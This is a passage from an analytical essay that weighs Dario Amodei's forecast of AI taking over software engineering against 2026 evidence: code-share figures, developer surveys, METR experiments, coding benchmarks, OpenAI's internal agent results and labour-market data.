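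Amodei predicted that a model might soon do most or all of an engineer's work, whereas Karpathy described people who had stopped writing most of their code but still directed and checked the agents that wrote it. If Amodei's Davos forecast came true in full, a model could also write the bank's specification, review the code and notice that attackers were locking customers out. Most of the steps Osmani assigned to people would no longer need a person. Gutowska, by contrast, treated agents as a tool for engineers to use rather than as something that builds a whole program by itself.

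Outlook Business blurred this difference in its subheading, which described agents as "taking over end-to-end implementation". Amodei had said "end to end" about the whole job, while Osmani gave agents the implementation and left people responsible for architecture and quality. The article's summary also stated that agentic engineering "is replacing" vibe coding as the professional default. Karpathy had written only that the workflow was "increasingly becoming" a default, and the article quoted him correctly further down. Other outlets also presented the new term as the end of the old one, including The Hans India in its headline, *Karpathy Says “Vibe Coding” Is Fading*. Karpathy had not said that, and Osmani thought vibe coding was still useful for prototypes and personal tools.

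The rest of the Outlook Business article was better than its headline, which said that software engineering might soon be obsolete. The article noted that coding is only one part of software engineering and accurately summarised Osmani's method, including his argument that AI-assisted development rewards good engineering discipline even more than traditional coding does. It ended with his view that AI coding "raises the bar" for software engineering rather than replacing it.

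Amodei and Osmani could both be right, because Osmani described what agents needed from people in February 2026 and Amodei predicted what models could do by January 2027. Osmani expected agents to keep improving, but he did not explain why they would never learn to do the planning and review he reserved for people. Karpathy was less sure that people would keep those tasks. In the Sequoia interview, he still found agents' code "very bloaty" and full of brittle shortcuts, but according to Dubach, he saw no fundamental reason AI companies could not train models to have better taste.

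## How far developers had stopped writing code by early 2026

Karpathy wrote, without giving data, that programming with agents was becoming a default for professionals. Surveys from early 2026 suggest that nearly all responding developers used AI and a little over half regularly used agents. Reports that developers had stopped writing code altogether came mainly from AI companies and a few independent developers.

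### What engineers at the leading labs reported

Boris Cherny made the most detailed claim. On 27 December 2025, he wrote that he had completed 259 pull requests in 30 days, adding 40,000 lines of code and removing 38,000, and that Claude Code had written every line (quoted in Willison, 2025). A month later he told Karpathy on X that Claude Code had written 100% of his code "for two+ months now" and that he didn't even make small edits by hand. He said he had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. He also wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of Anthropic.

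An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a lower figure, 70% to 90% for the whole company and about 90% for Claude Code's own code. In a podcast interview that The Pragmatic Engineer (2026) published on 4 March, Cherny himself said Claude Code wrote "something like 80%" of Anthropic's code on average. That is the middle of the spokesperson's range, so "pretty much 100%" was probably an exaggeration. Nolan's opening sentence, that engineers at Anthropic "are no longer writing the code that powers their products", was also too strong given the spokesperson's figure.

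An OpenAI researcher who posts on X as roon wrote, "100%, I don't write code anymore." Roon uses a pseudonym and gave no details, so outsiders can't check the claim. Roon also wrote that "programming always sucked", which suggests roon would have given it up sooner than most. Cherny and roon both worked for companies that sell coding agents. Their posts are good evidence that some professionals had stopped typing code, but not of how many had.

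Cherny's December totals are also a poor measure of how much he achieved. His code grew by only 2,000 lines in those 30 days, because he removed almost as much as he added. The totals would look the same whether he was replacing poor code with better code, which is useful work, or Claude was correcting its own earlier mistakes.

### Lower figures elsewhere

Kahn wrote in January that AI was writing between 25% and 40% of the code at other software companies, but he gave no source or date for this range. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in April 2025 that software had probably written "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today", according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. Repos are where a company stores its code, so taken literally his figure would include code from long before AI could program. He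 more likely meant new code. Salesforce gave a similar figure, and Google had reported more than 25% in late 2024.

The journal *Science* published a more careful measurement, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026), on 22 January, two days after the Davos forecast. Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python, rather than relying on what companies or developers said about themselves. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

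The researchers trained the classifier on functions whose origin they knew. Their human examples included functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed. To make AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from that description. Because the two versions did the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in how people and models write. On test data, it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time.

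The classifier still made mistakes, so the researchers corrected for them. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) set out the formula in an earlier version of the paper:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 33.2% of all functions, the estimated AI share is (0.332 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 29%. In that version, the researchers counted a function only if a developer had changed more than 80% of its lines, so small edits to old code did not affect the result.

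The researchers applied the method to 5 million functions from about 160,000 developers who had contributed to open-source projects on GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the functions from developers in the US, 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The US figure had been about 5% in 2022, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute that led the research.

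The 29% figure was already more than a year old when the study appeared, although the paper's abstract uses the word "currently" and Nolan wrote that 29% of functions "are now AI-written". The data end in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code, so the study is good evidence of how far chatbots and code-completion tools had spread by 2024, but not of how many people worked in the way Karpathy described. It also covers only open-source Python, and companies' private code could be different.

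### Why the percentages can't be compared

Cherny's 100% and the 29% from Science count different things, so they don't show that Anthropic was more than three times as far along as the rest of the United States. The choice of what to count can change the answer a great deal. For the bank's login limit, an agent wrote 400 lines, then cut them to 60 when the engineer objected. Suppose that in the same week she also writes three pull requests by hand, each of 20 lines.

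| What the bank counts | AI's part | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Lines of code merged | 60 of 120 | 50% |
| Lines of code generated | 400 of 460 | 87% |

All three percentages describe the same week's work, and an executive who wanted to impress investors could truthfully cite the last one. Anthropic itself has cautioned that counting lines of code rewards volume rather than quality, Fortune (2026) reported in June.

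The published figures also cover very different groups, from one engineer to a whole country, and come from different dates. Most of the speakers did not say whether they counted all AI-generated code or only the code that a team kept.

| Whose code | What the figure counts | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Cherny's | Pull requests and lines | December 2025 to January 2026 | 100% |
| Roon's | Not specified | January 2026 | 100% |
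| Anthropic's, from its spokesperson | Not specified | January 2026 | 70–90% |
| Anthropic's, from Cherny | Not specified, "on average" | March 2026 | About 80% |
| Other software companies' | Not specified | Reported January 2026 | 25–40% |
| Microsoft's | Code in its repositories | April 2025 | 20–30% |
| US developers' on GitHub | Open-source Python functions | End of 2024 | 29% |

The gap between Anthropic and other companies is probably too large for differences in counting alone to explain. Some of it comes from the dates of the figures. Nadella spoke eight months before coding agents began to work, in Karpathy's view, and the share of Microsoft's code written by AI had probably risen by January 2026.

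### The March 2025 forecast

These figures are good enough to judge Amodei's earlier forecast. In March 2025 he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months (June to September 2025) and might be writing almost all of it within a year (by March 2026).

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant the software industry's, he was wrong, because the figures for large companies other than Anthropic are far below 90%. After the six months were over, ITPro described the forecast as "nowhere nearly" a reality, but admitted that the share would be extremely hard to measure across industries.

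The forecast came closer to being right if Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. Redwood Research judged that the company had missed the deadline, and four months after it passed, the spokesperson's range only just reached 90%. Kahn thought the forecast had come true at Anthropic, but he described it as "up to 90%" by the end of 2025, which made it easier to meet. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic and many of its customers had already reached 90%. A few weeks later Cherny estimated 80%, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim unless Amodei was counting differently or thinking of particular teams. By Cherny's estimate, AI was also not writing essentially all of Anthropic's code by March 2026, though Amodei had said only that this "may" happen.

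This outcome supports Kahn's suspicion that Amodei judges other companies by Anthropic. Amodei was not far off about his own company but was very far off about the others. That is a good reason to doubt the Davos forecast if it is about what developers will do in practice, but it matters less if the forecast is about what AI will be able to do.

### How many developers used agents

In January and February 2026, Gergely Orosz surveyed subscribers to The Pragmatic Engineer, his newsletter for software engineers. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Orosz, 2026) reports that, of the 906 respondents, 95% used AI tools at least weekly, 56% said they did at least 70% of their engineering work with AI, and 55% regularly used agents. In March 2024, only one or two respondents had even experimented with agents.

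Orosz described a common arrangement in which Claude Code works in one window while the engineer reviews its changes in another. This is close to Osmani's version of agentic engineering. Engineers at staff level and above used agents the most, at 63%, compared with 46% of team leads and engineering managers. In the Thoughtworks findings, staff engineers used AI less often than juniors, but those findings covered AI in general rather than agents.

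The respondents subscribed to an industry newsletter and chose to answer its survey about AI tools, so they probably used those tools more than their colleagues did. Even among them, 45% did not regularly use agents. But about a third were engineering leaders, some of whom may write little code by any method, so the share of working engineers who regularly used agents could have been a little higher.

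*Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, put agent use at 59% in May, almost double the share in the company's last annual survey. That implies an earlier share of about 30%, so the figure for February 2026 was probably between the two. Most use at work involved a single agent with somebody monitoring it, which is much more cautious than Steinberger's practice of running three to eight at once. ITPro noted that 46% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey did not trust the accuracy of AI's output.

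Developers who use agents regularly may also still write most of their code by hand. Someone who only has an agent fix a few bugs every Friday, for example, could truthfully answer yes to Orosz's question. Neither survey therefore supports Karpathy's figure of 99% for the whole profession.

### How much Anthropic's engineers could delegate

Even engineers who no longer write code may not be able to hand a whole task to an agent. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

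The engineers tended to delegate work that was boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and to keep high-level design and anything that needed knowledge of the organisation. One found the "cold start problem" the biggest obstacle, because Claude began each task without the engineer's knowledge of the team's code. Several said the boundary between the two kinds of work kept shifting. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code use devoted to design or planning rose from 1% to about 10%.

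The share of their work that engineers can fully delegate is better evidence about the Davos forecast than the share of code written by AI. If a model could do most of an engineer's work end to end, engineers should be able to delegate most of it. In August 2025 they were a long way from doing so, although some took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all and others allowed for light oversight.

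The session records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, suggest that Claude was working more independently. The longest run of actions it took without human input in a session averaged 21.2 in August, up from 9.8 six months earlier, though a long run isn't necessarily a successful one. The August figure may be the source of the claim about 20 actions that Pan wrongly credited to Karpathy.

Anthropic acknowledged that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond to its survey, and that employees may have overpraised its product because their employer could see their names. Both problems would tend to raise the productivity estimates. The survey also predates the models that changed Karpathy's mind, so engineers could probably delegate more by February 2026.

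Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report*, published in January, repeated the main results without their date. The results came from a survey of 132 people at Anthropic, but the foreword says only that "developers" use AI in roughly 60% of their work and can fully delegate 0–20% of tasks. The report doesn't mention until later that the research was internal.

### METR's productivity experiment

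METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran experiments to measure how AI affects developers' work, but the effort nearly failed because so many developers did not want to work without AI. In its first study, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

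METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February, covering more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
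|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning members of that group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI may have made no difference. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the developers had kept some of the best tasks for AI out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halves the time needed for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five, but she submits only those other five, the experiment will show no benefit from AI.

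One developer completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement since early 2025.

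*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI cut task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks mattered, but 12% is still small compared with the savings developers reported.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). Speed can increase more than value if people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was of this kind. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they remembered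 that developers in the first study had overestimated how much AI helped them.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI is better evidence of whether it had become the default than the measured times are. By late 2025, many experienced programmers would rather give up paid work on their own projects than do half of it without AI. Even if they were wrong about how much time AI saved them, they could still have made it their normal way of working.

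### What developers learned with and without AI

Osmani's method depends on engineers who can find an agent's mistakes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial published in late January, tested whether people still learn to do that when AI helps them. In the trial, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

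Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The largest gap was on debugging questions, perhaps because those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Some developers in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

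Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so those two may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

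The assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, an old model by then, not a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because people would spend even less time thinking about what to ask. But Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge only minutes after the task, and a developer who uses Trio for a year might catch up. People may also need less of this knowledge as models improve, as Cherny predicted.

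The trial and the Science study are both evidence against the view of participants at the February Thoughtworks retreat that AI would help new recruits become useful sooner. In the Science study, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced, but only the experienced group produced significantly more with it. At 29% AI use, the experienced group's commits (saved sets of changes) rose by an estimated 6.2%. Both studies involved older tools, so they are better evidence about learning to program with a chatbot than about starting a career with agents.

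Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The participants were paid online workers with a reason to hurry, but like METR's volunteers, they had come to treat AI as a normal part of programming.

### For whom agents were the default

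In February 2026, most professional developers who answered surveys about AI used it in some form. Many engineers at Anthropic, and independent developers such as Willison and Steinberger who could choose their own tools, usually directed agents and wrote almost no code. For the profession as a whole, Karpathy was accurate in saying that this way of working was "increasingly becoming" the default, but Outlook Business's claim that agentic engineering "is replacing" vibe coding as the professional default was premature.

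Small companies had moved faster than large ones. In Orosz's survey, 75% of the smallest companies and teams used Claude Code, while GitHub Copilot, an older Microsoft tool, led at large companies. Orosz suspected that some large employers had not yet approved Claude Code, which was about nine months old. This fits Amodei's account of the checks that slow big companies down.

However, a company can adopt agents carefully and still write much of its code by hand. In a 2026 survey by Augment Code, which sells AI coding tools, teams of 201 to 1,000 engineers reported the lowest share of AI-generated code, at 37%, while teams of up to 10 reported more than 50%. But 61% of the large teams had agents running workflows under an engineer's oversight, compared with about a third of the small ones. The large teams may have been closer to agentic engineering by Osmani's standard, which is about supervision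 and quality, though they were further from Karpathy's 99%.

METR cited an estimate that Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of all commits on GitHub. That is a large share for one new product, but it doesn't show how many professionals had changed their habits, because GitHub also hosts work by students and hobbyists, and the estimate excludes every other agent.

The kind of software mattered too. Orosz had predicted at the start of the year that AI would write almost all code. At a conference he hosted in San Francisco in February, he met an engineer who programs embedded systems (the small computers inside other machines) in C and assembly language. He wrote in The Pragmatic Engineer that this engineer was still writing more code by hand than with agents.

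## How the forecast stood by December 2026

On 6 December 2026, the window for Amodei's Davos forecast had been open for four and a half months and was due to close on 20 January 2027. The best public models could finish some programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days, but agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. Researchers had found little evidence that AI was causing mass layoffs of software engineers, though there were signs that companies were hiring fewer people for office work.

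### Amodei's argument that automation can raise demand

Amodei sounded more hopeful about jobs in the spring. On 5 May, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York, he shared a stage with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described this as a shift from a story about jobs disappearing to one about jobs multiplying.

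In February, Amodei told Patel that engineers would still have work after models took over 90% of their tasks, because they would move on to new tasks. The last step he described to Patel was a 90% fall in demand for engineers. In May he left out that step but did not retract it. He also said that companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity".

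His argument relies on the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that when steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, total coal consumption rose because people found more uses for the cheaper steam power. The same could happen to engineers' time. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has ten engineers, and each finishes one feature in a 40-hour week. If AI takes over 36 of the 40 hours, the number of engineers the bank needs depends on how many features it wants.

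| Features the bank wants each week | Hours of engineers' time | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as before | 40 | 1 |
| 30 | 120 | 3 |
| 100 | 400 | 10 |
| 150 | 600 | 15 |

In general, the number of engineers needed changes by a factor of D × h, where D is the factor by which demand grows and h is the share of the work that people still do. Here h is 0.1, so the bank needs fewer engineers unless it wants at least ten times as many features. When Amodei said that "everyone" does the remaining 10%, he was assuming that demand grows tenfold.

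Whether it does depends partly on cost. At $100 an hour, a feature used to cost the bank $4,000. Suppose it now costs $800, half for the engineer and half for the AI. To keep all ten engineers busy, the bank would have to order 100 features a week for $80,000, twice what it spent before. A bank with years of neglected requests might do so for a while, but the hundredth feature is probably worth much less to it than the tenth. Altman predicted in January that people would want software written for one person or a small group, which could be one source of the extra demand. Neither he nor Amodei gave a figure for it.

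Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, which implies a smaller gain in output but fewer lost jobs. If engineers need four more hours to check each feature, people still do 20% of the work. Each engineer then produces five times as much instead of ten times, and demand has to grow only fivefold to keep the whole team employed.

Demand also takes time to grow. If the bank automated the work at once and its demand for features doubled every year, it would need two engineers after one year, four after two, eight after three and 16 after four. The team would end up larger, but most of its members would have had nothing to do in the meantime. Amodei acknowledged this problem, saying that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and could cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg thought this caveat weakened the argument. He also pointed out that the people who gain might not be the people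 who lose. Cheaper legal services could be good for partners at large law firms and bad for first-year associates, who used to review the documents.

Amodei and Dimon both supported help with lost wages and government-funded retraining. Dimon's model was the American programme for workers who lost their jobs after the North American Free Trade Agreement, though he admitted it had not worked because the benefits were too hard to get.

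### Altman's admission and McCrory's data

Altman admitted more directly that he had been wrong. He told Matt Comyn, chief executive of Commonwealth Bank, that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and added "I'm delighted to be wrong about this". The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* linked the change of tone to both companies' plans to go public. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but Altman's concession was consistent with research by the Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research centre, which had found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI. So far, David Sacks's January reading of the employment figures was holding up better than the gloomier executives' forecasts.

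After a brief period of reassurance, Amodei returned in June to a position on jobs close to the one he held in January. He argued that significant and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

In a headline on 11 July, Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper in India, attributed to Amodei the view that coding would disappear first and software engineering later. The remark probably dates from February, when he said on a podcast with Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian brokerage Zerodha, that "coding is going away first". *Anthropic CEO urges youth to choose people-focused careers* gives the English wording. Amodei corrected himself in the same sentence, saying that AI models were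 doing the coding first, which is a weaker claim. If the July article did reuse the podcast, it presented an old remark as news, as the viral post in September did.

The most substantial contribution that month was an essay on X by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. He wrote that the company did not yet "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory also compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, unemployment should have risen faster in the first group, but it had not. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

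Lichtenberg's headline that McCrory had explained why Amodei "was wrong" was premature. Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs covered one to five years from May 2025, and only 14 months had passed. He had also agreed at Davos that the effect had not yet arrived. McCrory's finding is stronger evidence against the version of the Davos forecast given by journalists who wrote that engineers would be "extinct" or "obsolete" within a year.

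McCrory's comparison also misses graduates who have never worked, because American statistics assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates while keeping their existing staff, unemployment among experienced programmers may hardly change.

McCrory attributed the small effect to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. He found no job in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, in which Claude handled every task. People who knew more about a subject also got better results from Claude and recovered more easily when it made mistakes. This fits Osmani's view that experts get more out of agents, and it counts against Kumar's claim that AI could make graduates as productive as experienced staff. But McCrory was measuring what people used Claude for, so he could not tell a task Claude couldn't do from one nobody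 had given it yet.

### What the best models could do

METR estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person, and defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes about half the time. When Amodei spoke at Davos, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted in January that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered that much too cautious (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because METR had already put the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

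METR then added longer, harder tasks with checkable answers. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The rise from five hours to 27 is only approximate because the new tasks differ from the old ones, but it is still fast enough to support Amodei's confidence about coding. It also makes Vempati's phrase "statistical reconstruction" a poor description of what the models can do.

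A 50% success rate is too low for most engineering, but this matters less when failures are easy to detect. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent that tried three times would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and a test could identify the successful attempt. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. When no test can distinguish a good answer from a bad one, as with the bank's policy on pending payments, someone still has to judge every attempt.

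METR also tried tasks of that kind, and the models did much worse. When it asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. These results support Hassabis's claims at Davos that work with verifiable output was easier to automate and that finding the right question was harder than solving an existing problem. They also weaken Amodei's claim to Patel that skills were already spreading from verifiable tasks to others, though philosophy and the design of AI tests are quite different from a bank's software.

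Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a test that comes closer to ordinary engineering. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks based on the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria for deciding whether they would merge a solution. Cognition argued that models had become very good at following long, careful instructions, which is what most coding tests measure, but still struggled to infer what a user wanted, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Cognition therefore gave the models less complete instructions.

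Some of the criteria cover thoroughness, such as whether an agent fixes a bug everywhere it exists when the prompt describes it in only one part of the program. At the bank, an agent might make the login limit ignore capitalization but leave the same error in the limit on password resets. The engineer who reported the first problem would expect the agent to look for the second without being told.

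At the launch on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each solution gets a weighted mark for how many of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any criterion that the developers consider essential, so the score is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. For example, if 60% of a model's solutions meet all the essential criteria and earn an average mark of 82%, the model's score is 0.60 × 0.82, or about 49%. If every task counts equally, the share of solutions that meet the essential criteria can't be lower than the score, so for Fable 5.2 it was at least 49.1% and probably higher.

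Cognition concluded that agentic software engineering "remains far from solved". If the forecast is read as a claim about capability, the result is evidence against "all" and leaves "most" uncertain. It supports Turkovic's point that much of an engineer's knowledge is never written into the instructions. But he had said that AI tools "cannot" make decisions that depend on that knowledge, and by November the best models were making many of them acceptably. The tasks also leave out the first and last parts of "end to end", which are deciding that a change is needed and running it once it is made.

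Scores depended heavily on the model. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version of the test to 45.5% on the harder one, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Amodei had spoken of "the model" without saying which one, and an engineer whose employer pays for a cheaper model could reasonably think his forecast was much further from coming true.

### What agents finished at work

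OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) covered real work that the company's researchers had given to agents. It estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

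The two kinds of work probably differ because someone monitoring a training run mostly watches known measurements for signs of trouble, while inference code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. Work on inference code is much closer to what software engineers do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the agents as stumbling on "core software engineering". It also reported OpenAI's view that "humans are still central" to AI development.

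These results are too low for the practice reading of the Davos forecast, even at a company that builds the agents and wants to use them. But they were improving quickly. If the share of two-to-four-hour tasks kept rising by 3.3 percentage points a month, it would reach about 56% in January 2027. That would be "most" of the tasks of that length that researchers chose to hand over, but not most of their work, because they presumably kept many tasks they expected an agent to fail.

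In September, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The two reports are compatible, since a system can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon. An announcement that AI "can" do a kind of work is therefore weak evidence of how often it will succeed.

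The technology writer Ramez Naam thought that such records discredited forecasts based on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The benchmark estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, a figure extrapolated from a different index rather than measured by METR. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the figure OpenAI's own records supported (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure Google's supported (about 9 minutes). The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when he compared estimates for the same models.

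The twelve-minute figure can be correct despite a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours if agents fail at some tasks of every length, perhaps because the instructions are unclear or the task is impossible. Naam discussed whether some tasks were impossible, and whether Anthropic's models were further ahead than those of OpenAI and Google. Even so, Turkovic and the Thoughtworks participants would have expected a large gap between tests and daily work. A developer who has to check every result because one in five may be wrong saves less time than the benchmarks suggest.

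The agents were also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000, more than most employers pay a software engineer. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but the bank would. Cost, like the security and compliance checks Amodei described to Patel, might therefore keep other companies from copying OpenAI's practice.

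Some large companies were nevertheless spending heavily. A software engineer with more than 15 years' experience at JPMorgan Chase, who blogs as ριтєя мαяχ (2026), wrote in *Coding is over. Get over it* that AI was "pervasive company wide" by September. The engineer added that people worked with it in very different ways, that the bank had sensible guardrails, and that it was too early to know whether the high costs would pay off. The author admits that this is one person's view of a very large company. But Turkovic had used a financial institution as his example of a place where Anthropic's experience would not apply, and this engineer at the biggest American bank thought that coding was over.

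Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind Claude Code and Cowork at Anthropic, said on Lenny's Podcast in June that "coding is no longer the bottleneck" (Richmond 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*). Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter. Rachel Laycock of Thoughtworks had argued in February that coding never was the bottleneck, and their remarks have similar practical consequences. If engineers ship eight times as much code but the product does not improve eight times as fast, something other than coding is limiting progress.

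Willison returned to the same podcast in November, in an episode titled "Coding is solved—now what do we do?" He had worked as a software engineer for 27 years and said the job had changed more in the past year than in all the others combined (Rachitsky, 2026). Asked whether the industry would still need experienced engineers, he listed the skills of knowing what can be built, what is worth building, and how to make it fast and secure. In *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that the only skill he saw fading was "the ability to sit down and type out the code". He found it hard to imagine people without technical knowledge making software good enough for others to use. His doubt is evidence against Cherny's prediction that everyone would code by the end of 2026, if coding means producing software that other people can rely on. It also supports Karpathy's choice of the word "engineering"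 for work in which people no longer write most of the code.

Amodei had raised coding at Davos because he thought it would speed up the building of better AI. METR examined this speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised the main result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In early 2026, Amodei had put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20%. The two figures measure different things, but the feedback loop he described, and his expectation that it would accelerate, both look more plausible than they did in January.

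Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam called the redactions irresponsible, arguing that Anthropic was making claims of great public importance and that OpenAI had shown a company could publish detailed figures.

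### Layoffs, hiring and missing jobs

Several technology companies blamed AI for layoffs in 2026, but the explanation often did not hold up under scrutiny. In June, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examined widely reported cases in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

| Company | Jobs cut | Link to AI | What Narayanan and Kapoor found |
|---|---|---|---|
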